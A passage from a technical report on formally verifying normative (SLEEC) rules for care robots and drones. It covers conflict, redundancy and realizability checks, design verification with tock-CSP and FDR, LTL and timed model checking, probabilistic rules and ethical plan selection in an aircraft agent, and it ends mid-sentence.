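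Suppose one rule forbids the call and the other forbids any further delay. These rules conflict, but in the usual style both processes would still accept `FetchIngredients`. FDR would report no deadlock, because the robot could keep fetching ingredients forever without time passing. Getir Yaman and colleagues therefore restrict each rule process to its own events, then loosen that restriction when they compare the process with a robot. The need for the restriction is less obvious when checking for redundancy, since a comparison of traces could tolerate the extra events.

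### Redundancy as refinement

One rule makes another redundant if the second allows everything that the first allows. After a pair of rules passes the conflict check, FDR tests for redundancy as a trace refinement. The comparison covers the events of the first rule and requires the measures that rule reads to have the same values in both traces.

A successful refinement test is undesirable here because it means that one of the rules is redundant. The stakeholders learn which rule is weaker but get no counterexample to examine. If the test fails, FDR returns a behaviour that one rule allows and the other forbids, which shows what the other rule contributes.

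A rule that mentions additional events is not normally redundant, but it can be if those events occur only in a branch that the robot never reaches. Getir Yaman and colleagues therefore recommend testing every pair of conflict-free rules with overlapping events for redundancy.

### What a comparison of pairs misses

The curtain rules from the N-Check example show the main weakness of this approach. In that example, r5 (open the curtains within 30 minutes of a dressed user's request) was redundant given r6 (signal after the request) and r7 (open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal). Suppose r6 allows ten minutes for the signal, which avoids the dispute over what a missing deadline means.

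| Rules in force | A behaviour they allow | Is r5 redundant? |
|---|---|---|
| r6 only | The robot signals at minute 5 and never opens the curtains. | no |
| r7 only | The robot never signals and never opens the curtains. | no |
| r6 and r7 | The robot signals at minute 10 and opens the curtains at minute 30. | yes |

The last behaviour uses all the time available, so for a single request r6 and r7 together guarantee everything that r5 requires. A tool that compares r5 with one rule at a time misses this, because neither r6 nor r7 is enough alone.

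Conflicts can involve three rules in the same way. Suppose the robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request and, if it fails, call support within another ten. A second rule bans opening the curtains for an hour after the user goes to bed, and a third bans calls to support for an hour after the user has declined one. The robot can obey the first two rules by calling support, or the first and third by opening the curtains. The two bans have no event in common, so the tool skips that pair. But if both bans start just before the request, the robot cannot obey all three rules. N-Check can find this conflict because it checks a duty's fallback together with every ban in the set.

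CSP also allows an engineer to compose r6 and r7 first and then test the result against r5, or to compose the entire rule set and search it for deadlocks. Getir Yaman and colleagues compare rules in pairs to keep model checking feasible, since the number of states can multiply with every process added. They expect a robot to have tens of rules rather than hundreds, which keeps the number of pairs manageable. Their stakeholders also liked working on two rules at a time and said that problems across a large set could be overwhelming.

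### Results and run times

Getir Yaman and colleagues tested the checks on rules from five experts in fields such as law, ethics and psychology, and added some rules of their own.

| Robot | Rules | Conflicting pairs | Redundant pairs | Rules after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting drone | 17 | 8 | 22 | 9 |
| Dressing robot | 21 | 3 | 6 | 16 |

The experts confirmed that every finding was genuine, but many were fairly mundane. The drone has few functions, so most participants had written similar rules for it. The dressing robot's conflicts arose because experts had written the same rule with different names for the robot's capabilities. Agreeing on a vocabulary first would probably have prevented several of these findings.

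The experimenters measured run times for the dressing robot's rules on a server with two terabytes of memory. Only 49 of the 210 possible pairs of rules shared an event. With the original deadlines, all conflict and redundancy checks together took at most 2,300 seconds. Doubling every deadline raised the maximum to 5,517 seconds, and quadrupling every deadline raised it to 19,123 seconds. With deadlines eight times as long, the redundancy check for the full rule set did not finish within six hours.

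Conflict checks were between about 2 and 20 times faster than redundancy checks, partly because a conflict check searches one process for deadlock, while a redundancy check tests refinement between two. Long deadlines slow the checks because every tock multiplies the combinations of measure values that FDR has to consider. LEGOS avoids this problem and took less than a minute for each of its nine rule sets, but the two evaluations used different rules and machines, so they are hard to compare directly.

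### Satisfiability as a sanity check in temporal logic

Temporal logic supports validating a rule set better than Getir Yaman and colleagues suggest. They chose tock-CSP partly because, in their view, temporal logic readily supports verifying a robot but not this kind of validation. Kristin Rozier and Moshe Vardi argued in *LTL Satisfiability Checking* (2007) that engineers should check their LTL specifications before using them on any system. A formula is useless as a requirement if no trace satisfies it or if every trace does, so they recommended testing each formula and its negation for satisfiability, then all the formulas together.

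An ordinary model checker can test whether a set of temporal-logic rules is consistent. The engineer builds a model that allows every possible behaviour and checks whether it always satisfies the negation of the specification. Any counterexample is a trace that satisfies the specification. Dedicated solvers do this with less effort. They return either an infinite trace that satisfies the formula or an unsatisfiable core, a smaller set of requirements that cannot all be satisfied together (*LTLGuard*, 2026). A core can contain any number of rules, so the method can find conflicts that involve more than two.

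The engineer checks for redundancy as in FOL*, by negating one rule, keeping the others and looking for a trace. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives a small example with two time-bounded requirements, `F[0,10] p` and `G[0,20] p`. If `p` means that the robot is with the user, the first requires the robot to be there at some point in the next ten minutes, and the second requires it to be there throughout the next twenty.

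```
G[0,10] ¬p  ∧  G[0,20] p      no solution: the first requirement is redundant
F[0,10] p   ∧  F[0,20] ¬p     has a solution: the second is not redundant
```

The same paper found that LTL solvers, where they apply, are faster than solvers for timed formulas. Its check for vacuous requirements can use LTL solvers only if the formulas contain just "eventually" or just "always". A SLEEC duty such as "after every alarm, a call follows within two minutes" uses both, so LTL solvers can't be used to check it for vacuity.

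For rules with triggers, an engineer must also require the triggers to occur, as N-Check does, but this may not be enough. If a trace must satisfy the formulas for ALMI's R2 and R3 and contain both a smoke alarm and a refused call after a fall, a solver can place the two events an hour apart.

### Real-time inconsistency

In *rt-Inconsistency* (2011), Amalinda Post, Jochen Hoenicke and Andreas Podelski call a set of requirements real-time inconsistent if some finite behaviour has not broken any requirement yet but cannot continue without breaking one. An ordinary satisfiability check misses this fault because it passes as long as at least one behaviour satisfies every requirement.

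Their method translates the requirements into automata with clocks and uses the model checker UPPAAL to search for such dead ends. They applied it to automotive requirements from Bosch. The idea resembles the deadlock search in tock-CSP, but the definition covers the whole set of requirements. It also resembles N-Check's situational conflict, which is tied to the trigger of a particular rule.

All three tests accept a continuation that depends on events outside the robot's control. Suppose ALMI must tell the user about each meal, and we add the rule `when InformUser then UserConfirms within 10 minutes`. There is always a continuation that obeys the rules, in which the user confirms in time, but no robot can guarantee it because the user can ignore the message.

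### Realizability

In a realizability check, the rules are the winning condition of a game between the robot and its environment. The environment chooses the smoke alarms, the falls and the user's answers, and the robot chooses its own actions without knowing what comes next. The rules are realizable if the robot has a strategy that obeys them whatever the environment does. The confirmation rule is not realizable, because the robot cannot obey it if the user stays silent.

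Engineers usually add assumptions about the environment, such as "the user always confirms within ten minutes". The robot then has to obey the rules only as long as the assumptions hold. This can make an unrealizable rule set realizable, but the robot is no longer guaranteed to obey the rules if an assumption fails, for example because the user is asleep and doesn't confirm in time.

A rule set can also be realizable but fail the search for dead ends. This happens when a robot can avoid a dead end by acting early, although a slower robot could get trapped. Such a rule set is acceptable only if the stakeholders are willing to rely on the robot's speed.

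### How hard the temporal checks are

In the worst case, these checks differ greatly in the time and memory they need. A problem in PSPACE can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the formula, although the running time may still be exponential. EXPSPACE allows exponential memory, and 2EXPTIME allows a running time with an exponential in the exponent. "Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in its class.

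| Check | Worst-case complexity |
|---|---|
| LTL satisfiability | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL realizability | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| MTL satisfiability, time in whole units | EXPSPACE-complete |
| MTL satisfiability, dense time, infinite traces | undecidable |

A. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved the first result in 1985, and Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved the second in 1989. Rajeev Alur and Thomas Henzinger established the third. When time is measured in whole units, MTL is harder than LTL partly because MTL writes a deadline as a number, while LTL needs a chain of X operators. Translating the deadline into LTL gives an engineer an easier problem but makes the formula much longer.

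The undecidability result is less serious for SLEEC rules than it sounds, because it depends on formulas that require an event at an exact distance in time, such as precisely 30 minutes later. Alur, Tomás Feder and Henzinger showed that satisfiability becomes decidable, and EXPSPACE-complete, if no interval is a single instant. The complexity drops to PSPACE if every bounded interval starts at zero. The duties and bans in ALMI's rules have this form, but a fallback that is due between minutes 30 and 40 does not.

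Worst-case results are also a poor guide to how hard it is to check a few dozen short rules. Solvers have improved considerably. *SAT-based Explicit LTLf Satisfiability Checking* (Li, Rozier and colleagues, 2018) reported a method for finite traces that was about four times as fast as the next-best solver. For realizability, many tools accept only GR(1), a restricted form of LTL that they can solve in time polynomial in the number of states.

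Rules with deadlines are often simpler still, because a breach always shows after a finite time. To play the game for R2 and the repaired R3, a program must track how long each duty has been pending and how much of the ban remains. By the author's own calculation, this gives 72 combinations in one-minute steps and about 1.8 million in one-second steps. A computer can search all the combinations in either case. But each further rule multiplies the total, so a set of 39 rules would need a more efficient representation.

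### The smoke alarm and the fall

ALMI's rule R2 requires an emergency call within two minutes of a smoke alarm, and R3 bans the call after a fall if the user does not assent. Calinescu and colleagues give the length of the ban as four minutes in the list of rules but three in the discussion. The calculations below use four. This report's author derived them from the published rules and semantics without using a tool.

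Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1.

```
minute                       0         1         2         3         4
R3   call banned             xxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxx
R2   call due                          ---------------------
```

The ban covers the whole period in which the robot has to call, as it does whenever the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. If the alarm sounds 2½ minutes after the fall, the call is due by minute 4½, and the robot can make it after the ban ends. Calinescu and colleagues say the conflict arises if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall, which is too wide a window for a four-minute ban. With a three-minute ban, the conflict would arise only if the alarm sounded within one minute of the fall.

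All the tests for dead ends find this fault. In tock-CSP, with one tock per minute, the rules deadlock after the trace `HumanOnFloor`, `humanAssents.false`, `tock`, `SmokeDetectorAlarm`, `tock`, `tock`, because R2 refuses another tock and R3 refuses the call. The rules are also unrealizable, because the robot cannot call at any point between the alarm and the deadline.

### Testing the one-minute repair

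The timelines below test the repaired rule, R3', and its one-minute ban with three sequences of events. In each, the user is responsive and refuses help, so the ban applies.

```
minute                       0         1         2         3
FALL FIRST
  fall at 0: call banned     xxxxxxxxxxx
  alarm at ½: call due            ---------------------
ALARM FIRST
  alarm at 0: call due       ---------------------
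  fall at 1½: call banned                   xxxxxxxxxxx
REPEATED FALLS
  falls at 0, 1 and 2        xxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxx
  alarm at ½: call due            ---------------------
```

As N-Check's definitions already showed, the repair works for a single fall before the alarm, but fails if the alarm comes first and the robot has not called by minute 1½. The composed processes also deadlock in the second case, so according to the published equations, rerunning the pairwise check should still report a conflict between R2 and R3'. A robot that calls at once avoids the deadlock, so this sequence of events does not make the rules unrealizable.

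Repeated fall reports can prevent the robot from calling before its deadline. The fall detector may well report `HumanOnFloor` repeatedly while the user lies on the floor, and under Feng and colleagues' semantics each report starts a new ban on calling. If reports arrive at minutes 0, 1 and 2, the robot may not call at any time before the deadline at minute 2½, however fast it is.

| Sequence under R2 and R3' | Pairwise deadlock check | Situational-conflict check | Can the robot avoid a breach? |
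|---|---|---|---|
| fall first | no conflict | no conflict | yes, by calling after the ban |
| alarm first, call delayed | conflict | conflict | yes, by calling at once |
| repeated falls | conflict | conflict | no |

Both conflict checks correctly reject the repair, but neither distinguishes a conflict that a robot can avoid by acting promptly from one that no robot can avoid. To make that distinction, the engineer needs a realizability check and an assumption about the fall detector. If the detector's reports always come at least two minutes apart, a robot that reacts within a second can obey R2 and R3' by calling at once or, if a ban is in force, as soon as it ends. If reports can come every minute, the robot has no strategy that ensures it obeys both rules.

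The tock-CSP version of the repeated falls differs in that each ban ends with a tock, after which the robot may call before the next `HumanOnFloor` arrives. The deadlock occurs only if `HumanOnFloor` comes before the call every time. The process also refuses any report that arrives during a ban, so it cannot represent a detector that fires every ten seconds.

A better repair would make an exception for fires. Calinescu and colleagues already assume one when they describe how ALMI would enforce its rules while running. Their guardrail blocks the call after a refusal except when a smoke alarm takes priority, but R3' contains no such exception. The team could add a measure `smokeAlarmActive` and apply the ban only when it is false. A fall after the alarm would then start no ban, and a ban from an earlier fall would end within a minute of the alarm, leaving the robot another minute to call. This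 would remove both conflicts between R2 and R3', provided the measure becomes true with the alarm and stays true for at least two minutes.

R3' can still conflict with itself. Suppose the user is unconscious at minute 0, which creates a duty to call by minute 4, and the robot delays. At minute 3½ the detector reports the fall again, but the user has woken up and refuses help. This creates a ban on calling until minute 4½, so the robot can no longer meet the deadline without breaking the ban. SLEEC-TK's conflict check would miss this, because it only compares different rules with each other and because the process for R3' does not accept a second fall event while it waits for the call. N-Check can find the conflict, since the normal form splits R3' into a duty and a ban. The stakeholders would then have to decide whether a refusal should cancel an earlier duty to call for help.

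## Verifying a robot's design by process-algebra refinement

A particular robot may still break a sound set of rules. Engineers can use SLEEC-TK to check for this before anyone builds the robot. The tool compares each rule's tock-CSP process with a second process that describes the robot's control software.

### From a diagram to a process

The second process starts as a drawing in RoboChart, whose state machines move from one state to another when an event occurs or a condition holds. A state can have actions that run when the robot enters it, stays in it or leaves it, and engineers can attach time budgets and deadlines.

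Getir Yaman and colleagues drew a small design for their firefighting drone. The drone starts in the `Init` state, where it reads the wind speed and temperature. If the battery becomes critical here, the state machine ends. If the wind is not strong and the temperature is above 35 °C, which suggests a fire, the drone moves to the `Recording` state and starts its camera. There it checks once per time unit whether a person is nearby and whether the battery is charged, and it sounds an alarm to warn people. If the battery becomes critical and is not sufficiently charged, the drone flies home.

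RoboTool, the editor for these diagrams, generates the tock-CSP process automatically. According to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), engineers can state simple properties such as freedom from deadlock without knowing how the generated process is built, but they must write CSP and know the generated names to state more complex refinement properties. SLEEC-TK lets them check rules without doing either. They add one line for each rule to the list of properties, and the tool reports whether the design passed. In the home-care example that Getir Yaman and colleagues published with the toolkit, the list has three such lines, plus two checks for determinism and freedom from deadlock.

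The deadlock check is essential because the rule check only detects forbidden behaviour. A faulty model that blocks every event, including tock, does nothing forbidden and so satisfies every rule.

### How the comparison works

For each rule, the check has four steps:

1. The team confirms that the design contains all the rule's events.
2. The tool disregards everything else the robot does. In the definition, this means deleting the other events from the design's traces. In practice, the tool loosens the rule process so that it accepts those events.
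3. It matches the measure values used by the rule with those in the design.
4. FDR searches for a trace of the design that the rule process does not allow. If there is none, the design passes. Otherwise FDR returns the trace.

With E for the rule's events and ↾ for "keep only", the definition is:

```
For every trace t1 of (Design ; Stop)
there is a trace t2 of Rule such that
   1.  t1 ↾ E = t2 ↾ E
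   2.  at each event in E, t1 and t2 record the same value
       for every measure in the rule
```

`Stop` covers designs that end, as the drone's does when the battery becomes critical in `Init`. A rule process never ends, so without `Stop` the design would fail simply for ending. `Stop` only lets time pass, so a duty pending when the machine ends can still miss its deadline.

The drone's first violation, of the five-minute ban on flying home after an alarm, shows the comparison at work. FDR found this trace of the design:

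```
windSpeed.light, temperature.36, CameraStart, personNearby.true,
BatteryCharged.false, SoundAlarm, tock, BatteryCritical, GoHome
```

If we keep only the rule's events and the tocks, the trace is `SoundAlarm`, `tock`, `GoHome`. One tock is one second, so the ban on `GoHome` still has 299 seconds left and the rule process refuses the event.

Getir Yaman and colleagues also leave out the tock when they explain this result, and their definition of E does not mention it. But a drone that waits the full five minutes before flying home would produce the same shortened sequence, `SoundAlarm`, `GoHome`. The check can distinguish these two drones only if E includes tock.

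### Measures that the design reads late or never

Ordinary refinement would reject many good designs because it treats reading a measure as an event like any other. The process for ALMI's rule R3 reads `humanAssents` after a fall, before the next tock, so a robot that takes ten seconds to ask the user would fail at once, even if it then called for help well before the deadline. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a rule that applies above a certain temperature. The robot doesn't need to measure the temperature itself if it can get this information elsewhere, because the rule restricts how the robot acts, not how it learns about its surroundings.

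The special conformance relation therefore lets the design take extra readings and take them in any order. It requires only that the design and the rule use the same values. Getir Yaman and colleagues also allow rules to use measures that the design does not contain.

The definition does not make clear which value applies when the design never reads a measure. A robot that calls emergency support after every fall without asking the user should fail R3, because the rule bans the call if the user refuses. But the definition requires only that some trace of the rule process match the robot's behaviour. If the design records no value for `humanAssents`, the rule process could supply "true" every time, and the robot would pass. The check would catch this fault only if it required a match for both values. A team could run this faulty robot through the tool before relying on a pass that involves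 an unread measure.

The check also depends on assumptions about timing, because a CSP process doesn't have to act as soon as it can. If one state machine is ready to send a message to another, any number of tocks may pass before it does, so FDR could report a missed deadline that the real software would meet. A priority operator, the subject of *Priorities in tock-CSP* (2019), solves this by blocking tock while an internal step is ready. Getir Yaman and colleagues say their check combines refinement with priorities, but don't give details.

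The environment can produce any event the design is ready to accept and any measure value within the declared range. A pass therefore covers unlikely combinations of events, and a violation may occur only under such a combination. For example, the trace that revealed a fault in the dressing robot includes a room temperature of −2 °C. Engineers can exclude impossible combinations by adding assumptions about the environment, as in a realizability check.

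### The ALMI counterexample, tock by tock

Calinescu and colleagues describe a version of ALMI whose engineers mistakenly gave the robot's current task priority over emergencies. The robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls. R3 requires it to call support within four minutes if the user assents. In this example, one tock is one minute.

| Events in the trace | Tocks since the fall | Status of R3 |
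|---|---|---|
| `MealTime`, `userOccupied.false`, `InformUser`, `tock`, `FetchingIngredients` | – | not triggered |
| `HumanOnFloor` | 0 | call due within four tocks |
| `tock`, `tock`, `tock` | 3 | one tock left |
| `AbandonFetchingIngredients` | 3 | one tock left |
| `tock` | 4 | call due before the next tock |
| `tock` | 5 | deadline missed |
| `humanAssents.true` | 5 | the user agrees to the call |
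| `CallEmergencySupport` | 5 | too late |

In the trace, the robot takes three tocks to abandon the ingredients and another two to obtain the user's assent. Shortening either delay by one tock would satisfy the rule, though a person lying on the floor would probably want a faster response than the rule requires.

The violation also depends on how the tool treats the late reading. R3 is conditional on whether the user assents at the time of the fall, but the robot finds out only five tocks later. If the user had refused at the time of the fall, the four-minute ban would have expired by the fifth tock, and the same call would have been allowed. So the tool must have applied the later "yes" to the moment of the fall. This is reasonable for a short delay, but a real user might refuse at first and then change their mind.

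With the tool's usual one-second tocks, a trace of the same fault would contain at least 241 tocks after the fall. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) note that non-technical users find such output hard to understand. Someone who knows both the rules and the design therefore has to explain the trace to the stakeholders.

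### Results for the drone and the dressing robot

Getir Yaman and colleagues checked the designs of the two robots whose rules they had already repaired. They report run times but not the number of states that FDR explored.

| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules after repair | 9 | 16 |
| Rules checked against the design | 2 | 5 |
| Passed | 1 | 4 |
| Failed | 1 | 1 |
| Run time | 14 seconds for two rules | 863 seconds for four rules |
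| Proposed change | revise the design | relax a deadline |

The checks covered only seven of the 25 rules. The experts were encouraged to imagine future capabilities, so many of the other rules mention events that the designs do not contain. Some excluded rules may still matter. One requires the dressing robot to use a particular kind of clothing for some users when dressing starts. The design includes the event that starts dressing but not the required response, so the robot would break this rule whenever the rule applied and no exception did. A team should therefore treat an excluded rule as a possible sign of a missing capability.

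### What the drone's results mean

The drone's original design broke the ban on flying home after an alarm. While repairing the rule set, the experts had limited this ban to cases where the battery is charged when the alarm sounds, and the same design passes the revised rule.

The drone's design fails the rule that the drone must go home when its battery is critical, unless a person is nearby and the temperature is above a set limit, in which case it must sound the alarm. In the design, the drone flies home without checking again whether anyone is there. Getir Yaman and colleagues conclude that the design has to change but do not report results for a corrected version.

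The battery rule has no deadline, so a trace check misses another problem. If the battery becomes critical in `Init`, the drone's machine ends and the drone never goes home. The check accepts this because the rule process will wait forever for `GoHome`. Adding a deadline to the rule would expose the fault.

### What the dressing robot's results mean

The dressing robot's design is larger, with state machines that run in parallel. One manages dressing, and another handles falls and requests to open the curtains. A dressing robot is also the worked example in the tutorial by Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti (2026), *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering*.

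The design failed this rule:

```
when DressingAbandoned then { RetryAgreed within 2 minutes
  otherwise { SupportCalled unless not assentToSupportCalls } }
```

In the counterexample, the user falls and agrees to a call, and the robot starts placing it. Meanwhile, a dressing session begins and is then abandoned. The design requires the call to go through within 60 seconds, but the process for this rule refuses `SupportCalled` for two minutes to give the user time to agree to another attempt.

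Most people would say the robot did nothing wrong, because it called support about the fall. The same thing happens with the curtain rule's fallback, where tock-CSP refuses an unrelated call for support that FOL* and MTL allow. The violation shows that even the loosened process used to check designs can refuse one of the rule's own events.

The domain expert consulted about the violation agreed that the 60-second deadline was too strict and should be relaxed. That repair is questionable because the published rule about falls also requires support within one minute, so a slower design could break that rule. Giving the two kinds of call different event names would be safer. The rule about abandoned dressing would then no longer block a call about a fall, and the robot could still get help quickly.

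The rules that passed need scrutiny too. One requires dressing to finish within two minutes if the user is underdressed, with shorter limits in a cold room. But the design issues `DressingComplete` whenever it leaves the dressing state, even if dressing failed. A robot that gives up after thirty seconds therefore meets the deadline with the user still undressed.

Another rule requires the robot to call support within a minute of a fall, `unless not assentToSupportCalls unless emergency`. Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that the robot needs the user's assent except in an emergency. But the last exception that applies takes precedence, and `unless emergency` specifies no response, so the robot would have no duty to call in an emergency. Writing `unless emergency then SupportCalled within 1 minutes` would express the intended meaning.

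The paper reports that the design satisfies the curtain rule, but its description of the design contradicts this. The rule requires the robot to open the curtains for a highly distressed user, even one who is underdressed. As described, the design refuses the request if the user is either underdressed or highly distressed. Either the description is inaccurate or the check missed a violation, and a test with a dressed but highly distressed user should show which.

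### Finite ranges, fixed constants and long deadlines

SLEEC-TK supplies a default range for each numeric measure. Users can override it, but a poor choice can make a result meaningless. Getir Yaman and colleagues mention 0 to 35 as an example of a finite interval. If an engineer used it for the drone's temperature, the drone could never leave `Init` to start its camera, because that requires a temperature above 35 °C. The design would then satisfy the ban on flying home after an alarm only because the alarm could never sound.

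A pass also applies only to the constant values used in the check. For example, the drone's battery rule refers to a maximum temperature. If the team does not set this limit until installation, it has to repeat the check with the chosen value.

Long deadlines enlarge the search here, as they do in the conflict and redundancy checks. A five-minute ban takes 300 one-second tocks, and another drone rule, with a 24-hour deadline, would take 86,400. Two true-or-false measures and a whole-number temperature from 0 to 50 have 204 combinations of values. Each can occur at any of the ban's 300 tocks, which gives up to 61,200 combinations before counting the robot's own states. Parallel state machines can multiply the number again.

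Checking the dressing robot's design took about 216 seconds per rule, roughly 30 times as long as the seven seconds for the drone. Both times are acceptable for a check that engineers run during development, and they can check several rules at once on separate computers. But two designs are too few to predict how long it would take to check a full care robot. Getir Yaman and colleagues note that FDR is not optimised for timed models, and suggest theorem proving as an alternative when the state space becomes too large. A proof can cover many states at once, but may need more work from a specialist.

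### From the verified design to the running robot

Even if engineers generate the robot's code from the verified RoboChart model, that model represents much of the robot as operations whose behaviour the engineers specify and measures whose values it takes as inputs.

In the model of the dressing robot, for example, the `Dress` operation represents the time that dressing takes. The verified dressing deadline therefore holds for the real robot only if its arm can dress a person that quickly, which engineers have to test. Likewise, the robot can meet the 60-second deadline for a support call only if the telephone connection is fast enough. If the network is down, the real robot can miss this deadline even though the model always meets it.

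Learned components widen the gap between the checked design and the running robot. ALMI needs a fall detector to produce `HumanOnFloor` and speech recognition to produce `humanAssents`. Calinescu and colleagues propose training the robot on examples of compliant and non-compliant behaviour, but the RoboChart check does not examine the trained network, so the team needs separate evidence of how often the network misreads a fall or an answer.

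Even a correct reading of a person's consent may be out of date. Consent may last for days or weeks, while a robot processes sensor data in fractions of a second. Calinescu and colleagues list this difference in timescales as an open problem, along with the difficulty of tracing a concept such as assent to particular actions in the software. The engineer has to decide how long a reading stays valid, and checking a model that always receives a current value would not reveal a bad choice.

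A robot that keeps learning after deployment may also stop matching its verified model. Some researchers therefore compare the running system with a CSP model, as in *Predictive Varanus* (2026). Others enforce the rules directly. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on firefighting drones with a method that also lets operators add or remove rules.

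## Verifying a robot's design with temporal logic or first-order logic

An engineer can write a rule as a temporal formula instead of a process, then search the robot's design for a run that breaks it. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual model of the design, a transition system. This model has a set of states, the possible steps between them, one or more initial states, and a label for each state that lists the propositions true there.

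### Model checking an LTL rule step by step

The following toy model is a version of the faulty ALMI design, in which the robot finishes its current task before dealing with an emergency. The smoke alarm can sound only while the robot is fetching ingredients, which keeps the model small.

| State | True propositions | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Idle (initial) | none | Idle, Fetch |
| Fetch | none | Fetch, Idle, Alarm |
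| Alarm | `alarm` | Finish |
| Finish | `finish` | Finish, Call |
| Call | `call` | Idle |

The rule is R2 without its deadline, `G( alarm ⇒ F call )`. A model checker tests it in five steps.

1. **Negate the rule.** The result is `F( alarm ∧ G ¬call )`, which describes the runs in which an alarm sounds and no call ever follows. Negating a formula takes one symbol, whereas turning an automaton for the rule into one for its opposite can be very expensive.
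2. **Turn the negation into an automaton.** Every LTL formula has an equivalent ω-automaton, a finite machine that accepts or rejects infinite sequences. This one has two states, Watch and Pending. It can stay in Watch whatever happens, and may move to Pending when an alarm sounds. In Pending it has no move for a call, so a call ends that attempt. It accepts a sequence if it can visit Pending infinitely often.
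3. **Form the product.** Each state of the product pairs a robot state with an automaton state. Of the ten possible pairs, the robot can reach seven.
4. **Search for an accepting run.** The number of pairs is finite, so an infinite run that keeps visiting Pending must repeat some pair. The checker therefore only has to look for a reachable loop that contains Pending. It finds one, because the robot can stay in Finish while the automaton stays in Pending.
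5. **Read the counterexample.** The robot goes from Idle to Fetch to Alarm, and then stays in Finish forever.

```
(Idle, Watch) → (Fetch, Watch) → (Alarm, Pending) → (Finish, Pending) ⟲
```

The engineer may object that no fetching task lasts forever. In that case the model lacks a fairness assumption, which excludes runs that are possible on paper but unrealistic. The formula `GF ¬finish` requires the robot to be outside the Finish state infinitely often, and the engineer can check the rule under that assumption:

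```
GF ¬finish  ⇒  G( alarm ⇒ F call )
```

The design now passes, because the only loop that broke the rule is the one that stays in Finish. But it would also pass if the robot spent an hour putting away the pasta before calling the fire brigade.

The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, although it rarely is for short rules. Combining the automaton with the robot model then multiplies its size by the number of robot states. A two-minute deadline in one-second steps would need an automaton that counts to 120.

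### Deadlines and timed automata

A timed automaton avoids the counting by adding clocks, which are variables that all increase at the same rate and that a transition can reset to zero. Suppose a clock x starts when the alarm sounds, the robot enters Finish at once, and finishing the task takes between one and three minutes. The engineer lets the robot move from Finish to Call only when x ≥ 1, and lets it stay in Finish only while x ≤ 3.

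To check R2 with its deadline, the engineer asks whether the robot can ever be in Finish with x > 2. It can, for example at two and a half minutes, so the design breaks the rule. Lowering the limit in Finish from three minutes to two makes the design pass, but somebody must then check that the real robot can drop its task that quickly.

The clock x can take infinitely many values, but this model compares it only with 1, 2 and 3, so a checker can treat all values between two neighbouring whole numbers alike. That leaves eight cases: the four whole numbers from 0 to 3, the three gaps between them, and all values above 3. UPPAAL, the tool that Post and colleagues used to find dead ends in automotive requirements, works with whole ranges such as 1 ≤ x ≤ 3. With one-second tocks, FDR would have to step through 180 tocks to cover the same three minutes.

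The rule usually has to take a simple form, such as a question about reachable states or a second small automaton that monitors the robot. Tumova and colleagues note that verification is generally decidable for LTL and generally undecidable for signal temporal logic, with MTL as a compromise. But model checking and satisfiability are both undecidable for full MTL over dense time and infinite traces.

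### "At least 99% of alarms answered in time"

No real telephone connection works every time, so stakeholders may accept a rule that allows rare failures. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can express such rules. Its formulas describe the tree of everything that could happen from a state, and Tumova and colleagues mention its use for robots with imprecise sensors or actuators. With one step per 30 seconds, the rule could be:

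```
P≥1 [ G( alarm ⇒ P≥0.99 [ F≤4 call ] ) ]
```

The inner part requires that a call goes through within four steps (two minutes) with a probability of at least 0.99. The outer part applies this requirement to every alarm the robot can encounter.

Suppose each call attempt takes 30 seconds and succeeds with probability 0.8, and that in one alarm out of ten the robot is busy and loses the first minute.

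| Robot when the alarm sounds | Attempts before the deadline | Probability of a call in time |
|---|---|---|
| free (90% of alarms) | 4 | 1 − 0.2⁴ = 0.9984 |
| busy (10% of alarms) | 2 | 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 |
| average | | 0.9 × 0.9984 + 0.1 × 0.96 ≈ 0.995 |

The robot answers 99.5% of alarms in time, so it satisfies the rule as most people would read it. But it fails the PCTL formula, which must also hold when the robot is busy. The stakeholders have to decide whether good performance in the other cases can make up for a 4% failure rate when the robot is busy.

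The result also depends on the probabilities being accurate. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8, the average falls to 98.4% and the robot fails under both readings. The calculation assumes that attempts fail independently, but if the network is down, all four will probably fail.

### Verifying ethical choices in an aircraft's agent

Researchers at Liverpool checked how a robot chooses between plans, whereas the rules so far restrict what it does. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way to show that an agent picks the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". The details below come from *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, a 2013 paper by the same four authors that describes a prototype.

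The prototype controls a simulated unmanned aircraft through a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Such an agent stores beliefs about its surroundings, long-term aims (desires) and the aims it is pursuing (intentions). A programmer supplies its plans for reacting to events. Its normal plans follow the Rules of the Air, and ethical reasoning begins only when no plan applies or the chosen plan has failed. The agent then requests new plans from an external planner, each with a list of the ethical concerns it might violate.

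Each concern has a rank, with higher numbers for graver violations. The agent first compares the gravest concern that each plan would violate, and if these are equal it compares the less grave ones. In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and has three places to land:

| Landing place | Ranks of the concerns at risk |
|---|---|
| field with power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| field with people | 5, 2 |
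| empty public road | 4, 2 |

The agent chooses the road because the field with people has the gravest violation, and the field with power lines ties with the road at rank 4 but also violates a concern of rank 3.

The authors verified a different scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The rules require a right turn, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans: a left turn, which breaks the turn-right rule (φ1); a return to base, which risks hitting an aircraft (φ4); and an emergency landing, which risks φ4 as well as low flight (φ2) and a collision with objects on the ground (φ3). They wrote four properties in LTL with an additional operator B, "the agent believes". The first and last are:

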